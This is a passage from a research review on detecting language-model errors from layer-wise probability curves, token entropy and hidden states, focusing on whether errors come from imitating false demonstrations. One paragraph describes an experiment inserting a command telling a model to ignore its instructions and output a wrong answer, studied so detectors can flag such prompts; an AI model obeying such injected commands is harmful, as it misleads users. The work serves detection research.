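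### From a curve to a classifier

Let $v$ be the first token of the model's answer. A lens decodes the hidden state at the last position of the prompt after each of the $L$ layers, which gives one probability per layer:

$$\mathbf{c}(v) = \big(p_1(v), p_2(v), \dots, p_L(v)\big).$$

For many questions, researchers collect curves showing how the answer's probability changes across layers. They check whether each answer is correct, train a classifier on most of the curves and test it on the rest.

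In a model with only four layers, a correct "francium" might have the curve (0.00, 0.01, 0.62, 0.90) and a wrong "radium" the curve (0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.35). Suppose a classifier multiplies the four values by −2, −2, 1 and 1, adds them up, subtracts 0.5, and labels positive scores correct. It gives "francium" a score of 1.00 and "radium" a score of −0.29. In this example, the last value alone would have been enough to tell the two apart. A curve is only useful if it adds information beyond the model's final confidence, which one can read without decoding any earlier layer.

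### The tuned lens

The shape of a curve also depends on the lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured how much the logit lens's average prediction differs from the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

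The tuned lens corrects for this with a translator, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The translators learn from ordinary text. Training minimises the divergence between the model's final prediction $p_L$ and the lens's prediction,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p_L(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

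The model itself doesn't change, and the translators never see which answers are true.

The logit lens therefore shows when a token is ready for output, while the tuned lens shows how well one can predict the final output from an earlier state. Under the tuned lens, a common word can get some probability in the first layers just because the model often outputs it.

### Facts the model gets right in one wording and wrong in another

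Jiang, Qi and colleagues introduced the classification of these curves in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024). They turned a collection of facts into more than 30,000 prompts, usually with three or four wordings per type of fact, and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat. If the model answered one wording correctly and another wrongly, they counted the wrong answer as an error about a known fact. For example, the model completed a statement about Isaac Barrow's expertise with "mathematics", but when the prompt asked for his professional field and ended with "It is", the model continued "not clear from the provided biographical information".

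The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the model had no pattern of errors to imitate. Requiring one right answer across a few wordings of a question is also a weaker test of knowledge than the repeated questioning Gekhman and colleagues used.

With the tuned lens, the probability of a correct answer's token typically started near zero and rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. A wrong answer's token often had some probability from the first layers on and rarely made a comparable jump. With the logit lens, that token became visible only in the last two layers.

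Jiang and colleagues also tracked the right answer across layers in prompts where the model failed to give it. At the layer where the right answer ranked first most often, it did so in 31% of these prompts on average, compared with 78% when the model answered correctly. Most of the errors thus seem to be failures to retrieve the fact. But in some cases, the right answer gained probability in the later middle layers and then lost it. Halawi and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy after false demonstrations. Since this pattern also occurs without demonstrations, it isn't enough by itself to show that demonstrations misled the model.

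For the classifier, Jiang and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups. The table shows its accuracy:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

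Unlike AUROCs, these accuracies depend on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If 80% of the answers were correct, a classifier that called every answer correct would score 80%. The researchers also shuffled all the curves before setting a fifth aside for testing, so curves for the same fact or the same wording could appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier may have partly learned which wordings tend to produce wrong answers.

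They sorted about 200 of the errors by hand. Of these, 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty, like the answer about Barrow, and 57 were irrelevant. The last two groups, nearly half of the total, didn't resemble a correct answer even on the surface.

### Aligned curves in multiple-choice questions

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found much smaller differences. They gave five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, again without demonstrations, and kept only single-letter replies. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones. They used the tuned lens to compute each letter's share of the offered letters' total probability at each layer, then averaged the chosen letters' curves separately for right and wrong answers.

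In all five models, both averages jumped at about the same layers. The average for wrong answers stayed lower after the jump, but Kim and colleagues saw no clear divergence that would point to a different process.

They also measured prediction depth, the layer after which the model's top choice no longer changes. In 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test set, wrong answers tended to have greater prediction depth. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in only 27 of them, and its highest value was 0.48. At a correlation of 0.3, one variable accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Models tend to settle on wrong answers slightly later, but the tendency is too weak to classify individual answers.

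Even this small delay may reflect difficulty more than error. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compared the prediction depth of test items in Pythia 12B with how late in training the model settled on its answers. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks (0.16 to 0.66), so items the model learned later also tended to take more layers.

### Why the two results differ

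The choice of token probably explains much of the disagreement. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth? (2025)* reports that early layers favour frequent tokens, and that models settle function words and valid answer options early, but content words and facts late. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a correct answer starts with a content word such as "mathematics", while many errors start with words such as "not". Such a word could have a flat curve that begins early even if the model had no trouble recalling a fact. When Kim and colleagues compared letters with letters, most of the difference disappeared. One could test this explanation by training the classifier only on errors that name a wrong entity.

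The studies also define errors differently. Kim and colleagues counted every wrong choice, whether or not the model knew the answer. They call for further tests on errors about known facts, but these might not produce clearer curves. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that wrong answers based on a strong learned association with the subject follow much the same recall process as correct ones. Detectors that read internal states scored an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors in a LLaMA model. A confident "radium" for Perey, who worked at the Radium Institute, should therefore be harder to detect than a refusal or an irrelevant phrase. The high accuracy in the known-facts study may be largely due to the half of its errors that are easier to detect.

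Averages can mislead in either direction. If half of the wrong answers jump at layer 10 and half at layer 25, their average climbs in two small steps, although no single curve does. Similar averages can also hide curves that a classifier could separate. Suppose the final probabilities average 0.8 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

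$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the AUROC is 0.92, and with $\sigma = 0.2$ it is 0.76. The gap between the averages is the same in both cases.

Kim and colleagues found that right and wrong answers emerge at similar layers, but they didn't train a classifier, so their results don't show that the curves are inseparable. A classifier could use the lower probability after the jump, although at the last layer that probability is just the model's final confidence. The two studies are therefore compatible, but they don't show how much the rest of the curve adds beyond that confidence.

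### Does the curve add to the final score?

A detector called CHAIR addresses this question directly. Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with several true and several false reference answers each. For every candidate answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the score at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$s_\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p_\ell(a_j \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

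Sun reduces the scores to six numbers: the final score and the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope across layers. Sun then ranks the candidates with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked a true answer first on 41% of the questions using the final score alone, and on 51% using CHAIR. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 48% to 53%. About 15 labelled questions were enough for a fairly stable gain. A classifier trained on MMLU exam questions improved Llama's result on TruthfulQA by 9 points, so it hadn't just learned the peculiarities of one dataset.

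This is better evidence that the curve contains extra information, but answer length may account for some of the gain. Longer answers get lower summed scores, and in the lower layers the curve's level depends mainly on the number of tokens. The classifier could use that level to correct the final score for length. In one question where Sun checked this, the true answers' scores still rose about 1.5 times as fast per token in the last layers. *TRACE* (2026), a later method that also follows candidate answers through all layers, divides each score by the number of tokens, which removes the most direct effect of length.

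CHAIR is also the only one of these detectors that its developer tested both with and without a demonstration. On MMLU, where the candidates are the letters of the options, it raised Llama's accuracy from 45% to 48% without demonstrations. With one demonstration, both CHAIR and the ordinary ranking scored 65%. The demonstration helped far more than the classifier, whose small gain may have come from correcting problems with the answer format. Sun didn't vary what the demonstration contained, so the experiment doesn't show what the curve of an imitated answer looks like.

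*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy instead of the probability of one token. At every layer, it applied the logit lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the running sum, then gave the three entropies to a small neural network. The network's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four datasets, and still averaged 0.85 when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text, scored only 0.53 to 0.75, so the layer measurements improved classification considerably. However, the models were given finished answers instead of generating their own, so the wrong answers may include words that the model would never have generated. Demonstrations again played no part.

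### Early emergence and stability

A token that emerges late or wavers across layers might also indicate uncertainty. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) noticed with the logit lens that well-established names and phrases often appear in early layers and then stay. Their detector, however, measures the cosine similarity $s^{(\ell)}$ between the hidden state at each layer and the state at the last layer, rather than the token's probability. The similarity is 1 when the two states point in the same direction.

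An algorithm finds the layer $\tau$ where this similarity curve bends most sharply. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to that layer. The convergence score is the average rise per layer after it. In that average, all intermediate terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\big(s^{(\ell)} - s^{(\ell-1)}\big) = \frac{1 - s^{(\tau)}}{L - \tau}.$$

The convergence score therefore doesn't depend on whether the later part of the curve is smooth. For a given $\tau$, the score is higher when the state is further from its final form, which fits poorly with the idea that confident tokens settle early.

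On four question-answering datasets, the full method had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Used alone, the stability score reached 0.41 to 0.71 and the convergence score 0.47 to 0.68, so each was often close to guessing. The full method also weights tokens by the attention they receive from one head, and replacing these weights with a plain average lowered the best result from 0.84 to 0.68. The full method's success is therefore only weak evidence that emergence or stability indicates knowledge. Three of the four datasets also supply a passage to answer from, and Bu and colleagues didn't compare different demonstrations.

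### A signal from the MLP layers

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much a token depends on a block of MLPs, the components that often retrieve facts. They set the MLP outputs in seven adjacent layers to zero and compared the token's probability before and after:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{without block}}(v).$$

A value of 3 means that the token is about 20 times as probable with the block as without it. The block was chosen for each model using questions that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the block covers layers 12 to 18.

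The signal was high for answers, names and numbers, and near zero for function words. In wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the false tokens had high values more often than the other tokens did, so a high value doesn't mean that the model has recalled a fact correctly.

Token choice may again explain part of this result. The false parts of an answer are mostly names and other content words, while the remaining tokens presumably include many function words, which have low values anyway. Comparing false names with true names would be more informative. Ryu and colleagues also used the signal during generation, penalising tokens with very high values. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA changed little, falling by 0.9 points in Llama and rising by 1.3 points in Mistral and 1.4 in Qwen.

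Their prompts contained no demonstrations, and they note that the method doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use knowledge the model has. An imitated answer could plausibly have a high or low value. Copying "D" from earlier answers may depend little on these MLPs, but producing "radium" by imitation probably depends on them more.

### A control for imitation

To link a curve to imitation, researchers have to change the prompt while keeping the answer the same. One experiment shows why changing the prompt alone isn't enough. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* added a command to multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B, telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. Detectors trained only on the curves of normal prompts identified the altered ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and with an AUROC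 of 0.59 to 0.81 on the others. However, the experiment tested whether the detectors could recognise prompts containing the command, not whether they could tell if the model obeyed it. A detector trained on prompts with true and false demonstrations could likewise learn to recognise the prompts rather than imitation.

*Semantic Gravity Wells (2026)* offers a better template, although it varies an instruction rather than demonstrations. It tracks a target word's probability across layers under an ordinary prompt and under an instruction not to use the word, comparing cases in which the prompt favours the word equally strongly. Under the ordinary prompt, the probability curves were almost identical whether or not the model followed the instruction when given it. With the instruction, the curves separated in the last six of 28 layers. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell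 when the model complied, but kept rising when it failed.

A similar comparison for demonstrations could build on the experiment by Yan and colleagues in which every demonstrated answer was D. The test question asks which element Perey discovered and offers four options. The researchers first confirm that the model reliably chooses francium under neutral prompts, wherever that option stands. They then put the same five demonstrations, all correct, in front of the question. In one version, the demonstrated answers are spread over the letters. In the other, a different order of the options makes every answer D. Both versions contain the same questions and options in the same format. The researchers collect the cases in which the model answers "D":

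| Demonstrated answers | Option D in the test question | What produced the "D" |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the letters | Francium | Knowledge |
| Always D | Radium | Probably imitation |
| Spread over the letters | Radium | An error without one-sided demonstrations |
| Always D | Francium | Knowledge, imitation or both |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, where the question and the output token are identical. The researchers should match these cases by the final probability of "D", so that the classifier can't rely on confidence alone. They should also keep all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set.

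The other rows help rule out two false conclusions. If the classifier flags the third row as often as the second, it detects errors rather than imitation. If it flags nearly everything in the fourth row, including answers the model also gives after balanced demonstrations, it has probably learned to recognise one-sided prompts. Testing it with demonstrations whose answer is always B would show whether it has learned something specific to the letter D.

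This would take many questions, because one-sided demonstrations lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy by only about 6 points on questions whose answer wasn't D. At that rate, 2,000 questions might yield little more than a hundred imitated errors. Errors in the third row will be rarer still for facts the model reliably knows. Answering with a letter also involves choosing among options more than recalling a name. A second experiment could therefore let the model answer freely after true and false demonstrations and track the probabilities of both "francium" and "radium" across layers, whichever one it writes.

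## Uncertainty from token to token as the answer is written

A curve across layers describes the choice of a single token, but most answers have several tokens, and the demonstrations may determine only some of them. The model easily predicts a marker, set phrase or full stop that recurs in every demonstration, partly because of the token co-occurrence reinforcement that Yan and colleagues measured. Names and numbers change between demonstrations, so the model has to recall them, work them out or guess, and a guess should spread the probability over several candidates. A brief rise in uncertainty in otherwise predictable text would therefore suggest that the model copied the form of an answer but guessed its content.

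### A guess inside a predictable format

Suppose every demonstration answers in a full sentence, and the model writes "The element that Perey discovered was radium." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the answer has eight tokens. The model gives each of the seven format tokens a probability of 0.97 and leaves 0.03 for one alternative, which is an entropy of about 0.19 bits. It doesn't know the element and spreads its prediction evenly over ten names, which is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The mean is

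$$\frac{7 \times 0.19 + 3.32}{8} \approx 0.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The name accounts for about 70% of the total uncertainty, but the mean per token doesn't show this. A model that split the probability 86 to 14 between two options at every token would have the same mean without ever making a ten-way guess. Adding twelve more format tokens would lower the mean to 0.35 bits, but the model would be just as uncertain about the element.

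Measures based on the probability of the chosen tokens have the same weakness. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey, describe methods that give each token $y_l$ its own weight $w_l$:

$$\bar{P}(y) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)^{w_l}.$$

With equal weights of 1/8, the sentence about Perey scores 0.73, which would suggest that the model is fairly sure of every word. If the name gets half of the total weight, the score falls to 0.31. The methods MARS and TokenSAR give more weight to tokens that answer the question or carry much of the meaning.

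Using the highest token entropy in the answer instead of the mean would flag the guess, but it would also flag harmless choices of wording. A model that knows the answer might begin with "Francium", "It" or "The" with equal probability, so the first token would have 1.58 bits of entropy even though the model has no doubt about the element. Demonstrations remove this uncertainty by fixing the wording, so they can lower an answer's entropy without adding knowledge.

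### The first token of an error

In real text, the uncertainty is concentrated at the start of an error. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied documents, in which annotators had marked every passage that contradicted the document or had no support in it. They recomputed the token probabilities for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages, and compared the tokens at each position in a marked passage with unmarked tokens. Entropy distinguished the first token of a marked passage from unmarked tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8. For later tokens, no measure did much better than the chance level of 0.5.

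Later tokens look confident because the model predicts them from text that already contains the error. The entropy of a name divides into two parts:

$$H(\text{name}) = H(\text{first token}) + H(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token}).$$

If ten equally likely candidate names begin with ten different tokens, the first token carries all 3.32 bits of uncertainty and the rest of the name carries none. If the names instead fall into two groups of five, with each group sharing a first token, the first token carries 1 bit and the next carries 2.32 bits.

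Kang and colleagues describe one remedy, a method called Focus. It adds the uncertainty of earlier tokens to each token that attends to them, weighted by the attention. A token with an uncertainty of 0.1 that gives 40% of its attention to a first token with an uncertainty of 3 would then score 0.1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.3.

The first-token effect varied widely between responses. As in Ryu and colleagues' study, part of the effect may come from comparing names with function words and word endings, which are probably easier to predict. The marked passages are also errors about a supplied document, and Snel and Oh didn't vary any demonstrations, so their experiment shows where uncertainty occurs within an error but not whether the error came from imitation.

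### An outside scorer and the effect of style

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) also used RAGTruth, but computed the entropy with TinyLlama, a small separate model that reads the finished text. This works even for models whose probabilities are not public. Itkin aligned 1,136 marked passages of at least three tokens by their first token. On average, the entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 nats at the onset (about 1.7 to 2.4 bits).

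Part of the apparent signal, however, reflects which model wrote the text. RAGTruth contains responses from six models to the same requests, so Itkin could compare responses with and without an error. Entropy was 0.295 higher in the response with the error when the two came from different models, but only 0.090 higher when both came from the same model. The gap was therefore about 70% smaller within one model, and Itkin attributes part of the larger gap to differences in style. A score for how strongly the text contradicts the document showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 0.052 within one model and only 0.002 across models.

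This matters for surface mimicry because demonstrations change a model's style. An outside scorer may assign low probability to an answer only because the demonstrations made it terser or gave it an unusual format.

TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.551 when used alone as a detector. Itkin attributes this to using a model other than the one that wrote the text. The score also covers all the tokens in each marked passage, and Snel and Oh found that later tokens are hard to detect even with probabilities from the model that wrote the text.

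Combining 33 measurements per token worked much better, especially when a network read them in order. The network's AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a classifier that judged each token separately and 0.791 for the same network trained and tested on shuffled tokens. The network may use evidence from the start of an error to detect the confident tokens that follow. But the token after a marked one is also marked 90% of the time, so the network could gain simply by expecting a run of errors to continue. Most of its success didn't depend on entropy. With only simple text features, such as whether a word appears in the document, it reached 0.832 in a single run, and adding all the other measurements raised this to 0.845.

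### Comparing several sampled answers

Token entropy mixes doubt about a fact with a choice of wording. Sampling-based consistency measures try to separate the two by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. For semantic entropy, a language-inference model puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. Each group $C_m$ gets a share of the total probability of the sampled answers $r$, and the entropy is computed over the groups:

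$$p(C_m \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{r \in C_m} p(r \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(r_j \mid x)}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_m p(C_m \mid x) \log_2 p(C_m \mid x).$$

Suppose that five of ten equally weighted samples are "francium", two are "the element francium" and three are "radium". The entropy over the three different texts is 1.49 bits. Grouping the samples by meaning leaves two groups, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and a semantic entropy of 0.88 bits. If all ten samples meant "radium", the semantic entropy would be zero.

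Two related measures work without token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT counts how many samples support the main answer, and the degree measure scores how close the samples are in meaning. In Kang and colleagues' comparison using Llama-3 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and MARS, which needs only one answer, reached 0.76.

Format can still affect measured uncertainty after answers are grouped by meaning. "Francium" and "francium, in 1939" name the same element, but the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one, so they may end up in different groups. A model that varies how much detail it gives can therefore look uncertain about a fact it has learned.

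### What short-answer demonstrations do to the detectors

Adding demonstrations can change how well these measures detect errors, even if the demonstrations contain no mistakes. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on question answering made several detectors better at separating right from wrong answers. The fine-tuned models also gave shorter and more uniform answers. To test whether format alone could explain the improvement, the researchers put short-answer demonstrations in the prompt of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without changing its weights.

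They used ten demonstrations for TriviaQA and for NQ-Open, another set of general-knowledge questions. For SQuAD, where a passage in the prompt contains the answer, they used five and told the model to answer in the passage's exact words. Of the seven detectors they tested, three compare ten sampled answers, two use the probability of the answer, and two use entropy. The table gives the average AUROC of each family of detectors without and with demonstrations, and the standard deviation of answer length in tokens.

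| Questions | Consistency | Answer probability | Entropy | Spread of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 5.0 → 9.0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 4.3 → 4.4 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 4.7 → 2.4 |

All seven detectors got worse on NQ-Open and TriviaQA and better on SQuAD. The consistency detectors changed least on the general-knowledge questions, and their losses on TriviaQA were within the variation between random seeds. The largest change was for mean token entropy, whose score on SQuAD rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

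Hu and colleagues conclude that the detectors depend on how much the format varies, not on how long the answers are. Demonstrations made answers shorter on average in all three sets, but made their lengths more uniform only on SQuAD. On NQ-Open, the median fell from 13 tokens to 8 while the longest answer grew from 20 to 39, so the demonstrations produced a mixture of short and long answers. Fine-tuning made answer lengths more uniform on all three sets.

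This explanation fits the consistency detectors best, since they compare answers with one another. But it is based on three sets of questions and one model, and SQuAD differs from the other sets in more than the spread of lengths. On TriviaQA, the spread hardly changed, yet the AUROC of one entropy detector fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The demonstrations may also have changed which questions the model got wrong, in which case the AUROCs before and after measure how well the detectors catch different errors.

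Whatever the exact cause, the experiment shows why researchers have to keep the format constant when testing for imitation. If they compare answers given after false demonstrations with answers given after none, a change in entropy may come from the shorter format, the more uniform wording or the false content. To isolate the effect of the false content, they can match true and false demonstrations in format and answer length, and measure entropy only at the answer.

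### A text as a path through embedding space

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) describes a detector that needs neither token probabilities nor repeated samples. It runs a finished text through an embedding model, which turns each token into a vector $y_k$. These vectors form a path, and the detector checks whether the path moves more like those of correct texts or those of hallucinated ones.

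It does this in two steps. The researchers first keep the 500 directions in which the vectors vary most and extend each vector with products of some of its entries, which gives $z_k$. From texts that people have already labelled, they then fit two matrices that predict the next vector from the current one. $A_c$ comes from correct texts and $A_h$ from hallucinated ones. For a new text of $L$ tokens, they compare the prediction errors $\epsilon_{c,k}$ and $\epsilon_{h,k}$ of the two matrices:

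$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \epsilon_{h,k}^2} - \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \epsilon_{c,k}^2}.$$

A low score means that the matrix from hallucinated texts predicts the path better. If that matrix has an error of 0.9 at every step and the other has an error of 1.0, a text of 10 tokens scores −0.3 and a text of 145 tokens scores −1.2, because the same difference at each step adds up over a longer text.

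The results therefore depend on length. On news summaries from the HaluEval benchmark, the method's AUROC with the smallest embedding model was 0.88 over all texts and 0.97 over those with at least 150 tokens. With the largest model, it was 0.999 at every length. A one-token answer such as "D" has no token-to-token step, so its score is always zero. So the method is unsuited to the short answers in most experiments on demonstrations, though it might work on long written solutions.

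The near-perfect result on HaluEval may partly reflect who wrote each text, since the correct texts are reference summaries and the hallucinated ones are machine-written. Itkin found the same kind of confound. On FELM, a set of answers on several subjects, balanced accuracy was only 64–68%, where guessing gives 50%. The matrices also transferred poorly from one embedding model to another. On HaluEval, balanced accuracy fell from 80–99% to 49–63%, although Wilson and Akrout find it surprising that the matrices transferred at all. Wilson and Akrout didn't test answers produced after different demonstrations.

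### Confident errors and copied errors

Low uncertainty does not show that a model knows the answer. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, before fine-tuning and without demonstrations, and found 34.7% of the wrong answers in the half of all answers that the model was most confident in. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, that figure would have been about 50%, so confidence carried some information.

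Such confidence can come from a false belief stored in the weights. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes hallucinations with low uncertainty mainly to this cause. According to the paper, errors from missing knowledge, excessive randomness or unfaithful generation are easier to detect. The paper offers this explanation for the exceptions it observed but does not test it separately.

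Repeated sampling doesn't solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples, and compared them with wrong answers that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROCs were:

| Measure | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
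| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is almost guaranteed by definition, because 15 samples with the same meaning form a single group. Scores below 0.5 mean that the right answers varied more than these errors did. The drop in token probability is more informative, since the researchers didn't select the errors by that measure. In tests of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

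Different models rarely share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. Asking another model may therefore expose a false belief. For an imitated answer, however, the other model should be given the question without the false demonstrations, because it might copy the same error from them.

Prompts can also lead a model to make confident errors on questions it can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, then changed the surrounding text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, the weaker of two students, Bob, only needs to pass a test. Each prompt also included one demonstration intended to guide the model towards the right answer.

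The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the next candidate, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors, but between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. About 20% of the errors in the child version had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version of the model. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later found a similar share of confident errors despite knowledge (9–43%), and they treat certainty and knowledge as separate properties of an error.

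When the researchers measured certainty by first-token probability in Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors from the two prompts overlapped by 27%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 4%, so the confident errors were not just noise. In the Bob version, the model may have been imitating a weak student, which would make this an example of confident imitation. But the prompts contained no series of false answers to continue, so the result is only indirect evidence about surface mimicry.

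The repeated "Answer is A" in Yan and colleagues' study is more direct evidence that a model's predictions can be confident when it copies. But imitation can also leave the model uncertain. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, one false demonstration among correct ones split the model's prediction between two operations. Entropy after demonstrations therefore seems to depend partly on how well the demonstrations agree. None of the uncertainty studies above measured entropy for answers copied from false demonstrations.

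Researchers can interpret a confident answer more easily if they ask the same question again after correct demonstrations in the same format. Suppose the model wrote "radium" with an entropy of 0.2 bits after false demonstrations. If it writes "radium" just as confidently after correct ones, it probably has a false belief. If its prediction now spreads over ten elements, the certainty came from the first prompt. If it confidently writes "francium", the correct answer, it could answer correctly all along, and the false demonstrations led it either to imitate an error or to apply a rule such as "name the next element".

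## Hidden states when a model lacks knowledge and when it errs despite having it

A probe trained only on imitated errors and correct answers may learn to detect errors in general, so researchers also need errors on questions that the model can't answer at all. Simhi and colleagues collected all three kinds of answer from the same models, using false question-and-answer pairs like the one about hydrogen and helium, then looked for differences in the hidden states.

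### Labelling errors by knowledge

They drew 30,000 questions from TriviaQA and 30,000 from Natural Questions, a similar dataset, and tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each question followed three correct demonstrations. The model gave one greedy answer and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, each at most five tokens long. A question counted as known if all six answers contained the exact text of the right answer, and as unknown if none did. On TriviaQA, 15,829 questions counted as known for Llama and 7,356 as unknown.

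Only about 5% of questions fell in between, compared with about 40% in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, but Simhi and colleagues also used a single prompt and a low temperature instead of ten sets of demonstrations, so an answer that depends on the choice of demonstrations can be labelled as known. Simhi and colleagues checked their labels on 1,000 questions by changing one setting at a time. The labels agreed in 92–94% of cases on average, but in only about 80% when one of the prompts had no demonstrations.

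In the second step, they asked each known question again under a prompt that might mislead the model. A wrong greedy answer now counted as an error despite knowledge. They used four kinds of prompt:

- The truthful prompt asks for accurate answers and gives one demonstration.
- The persona prompt asks for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother, and also gives one demonstration.
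- The Alice-and-Bob prompt is the one about the weaker student, Bob, and contains typing errors.
- The snowballing prompt gives three false question-and-answer pairs. Its name comes from the observation that one error in a text can lead a model to make more.

The table shows how often the models then got known questions wrong. Each range covers the three models.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
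|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

False demonstrations raise the error rate, but the first row shows that many errors despite knowledge occur without them. On Natural Questions, Llama's rate was 11.9% with the truthful prompt and 15.7% with the snowballing one, so false demonstrations may account for only about a quarter of the errors under the snowballing prompt. Gemma's rates were 8.2% and 23.5%, so for Gemma the share may be about two thirds. These shares are rough because the truthful prompt has one demonstration and the snowballing prompt has three.

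The neutral prompt is a closer match for the snowballing prompt. Both draw on the same list of 20 questions in the same format, but the neutral prompt gives right answers and the snowballing prompt gives wrong ones. A few of the wrong answers are nearly right, such as 300,000 kilometres per second for the speed of light. Most are plainly wrong but of the right kind, such as Berlin for the capital of France. After these wrong answers, Gemma named Mary instead of Bathsheba as the mother of Solomon, and Llama named John F. Kennedy instead of Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of united Germany.

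These errors are consistent with imitation, but they could also occur because the model infers that the prompt calls for wrong answers. The labels show that the model could have answered correctly but don't explain why it didn't.

### A corrective instruction

Simhi and colleagues then began each prompt with a sentence asking for factual and precise answers despite any problems in the text. They tested this on 500 random errors of each type for every combination of model, question set and prompt. The added sentence corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but at most 3.2% of the errors made from ignorance.

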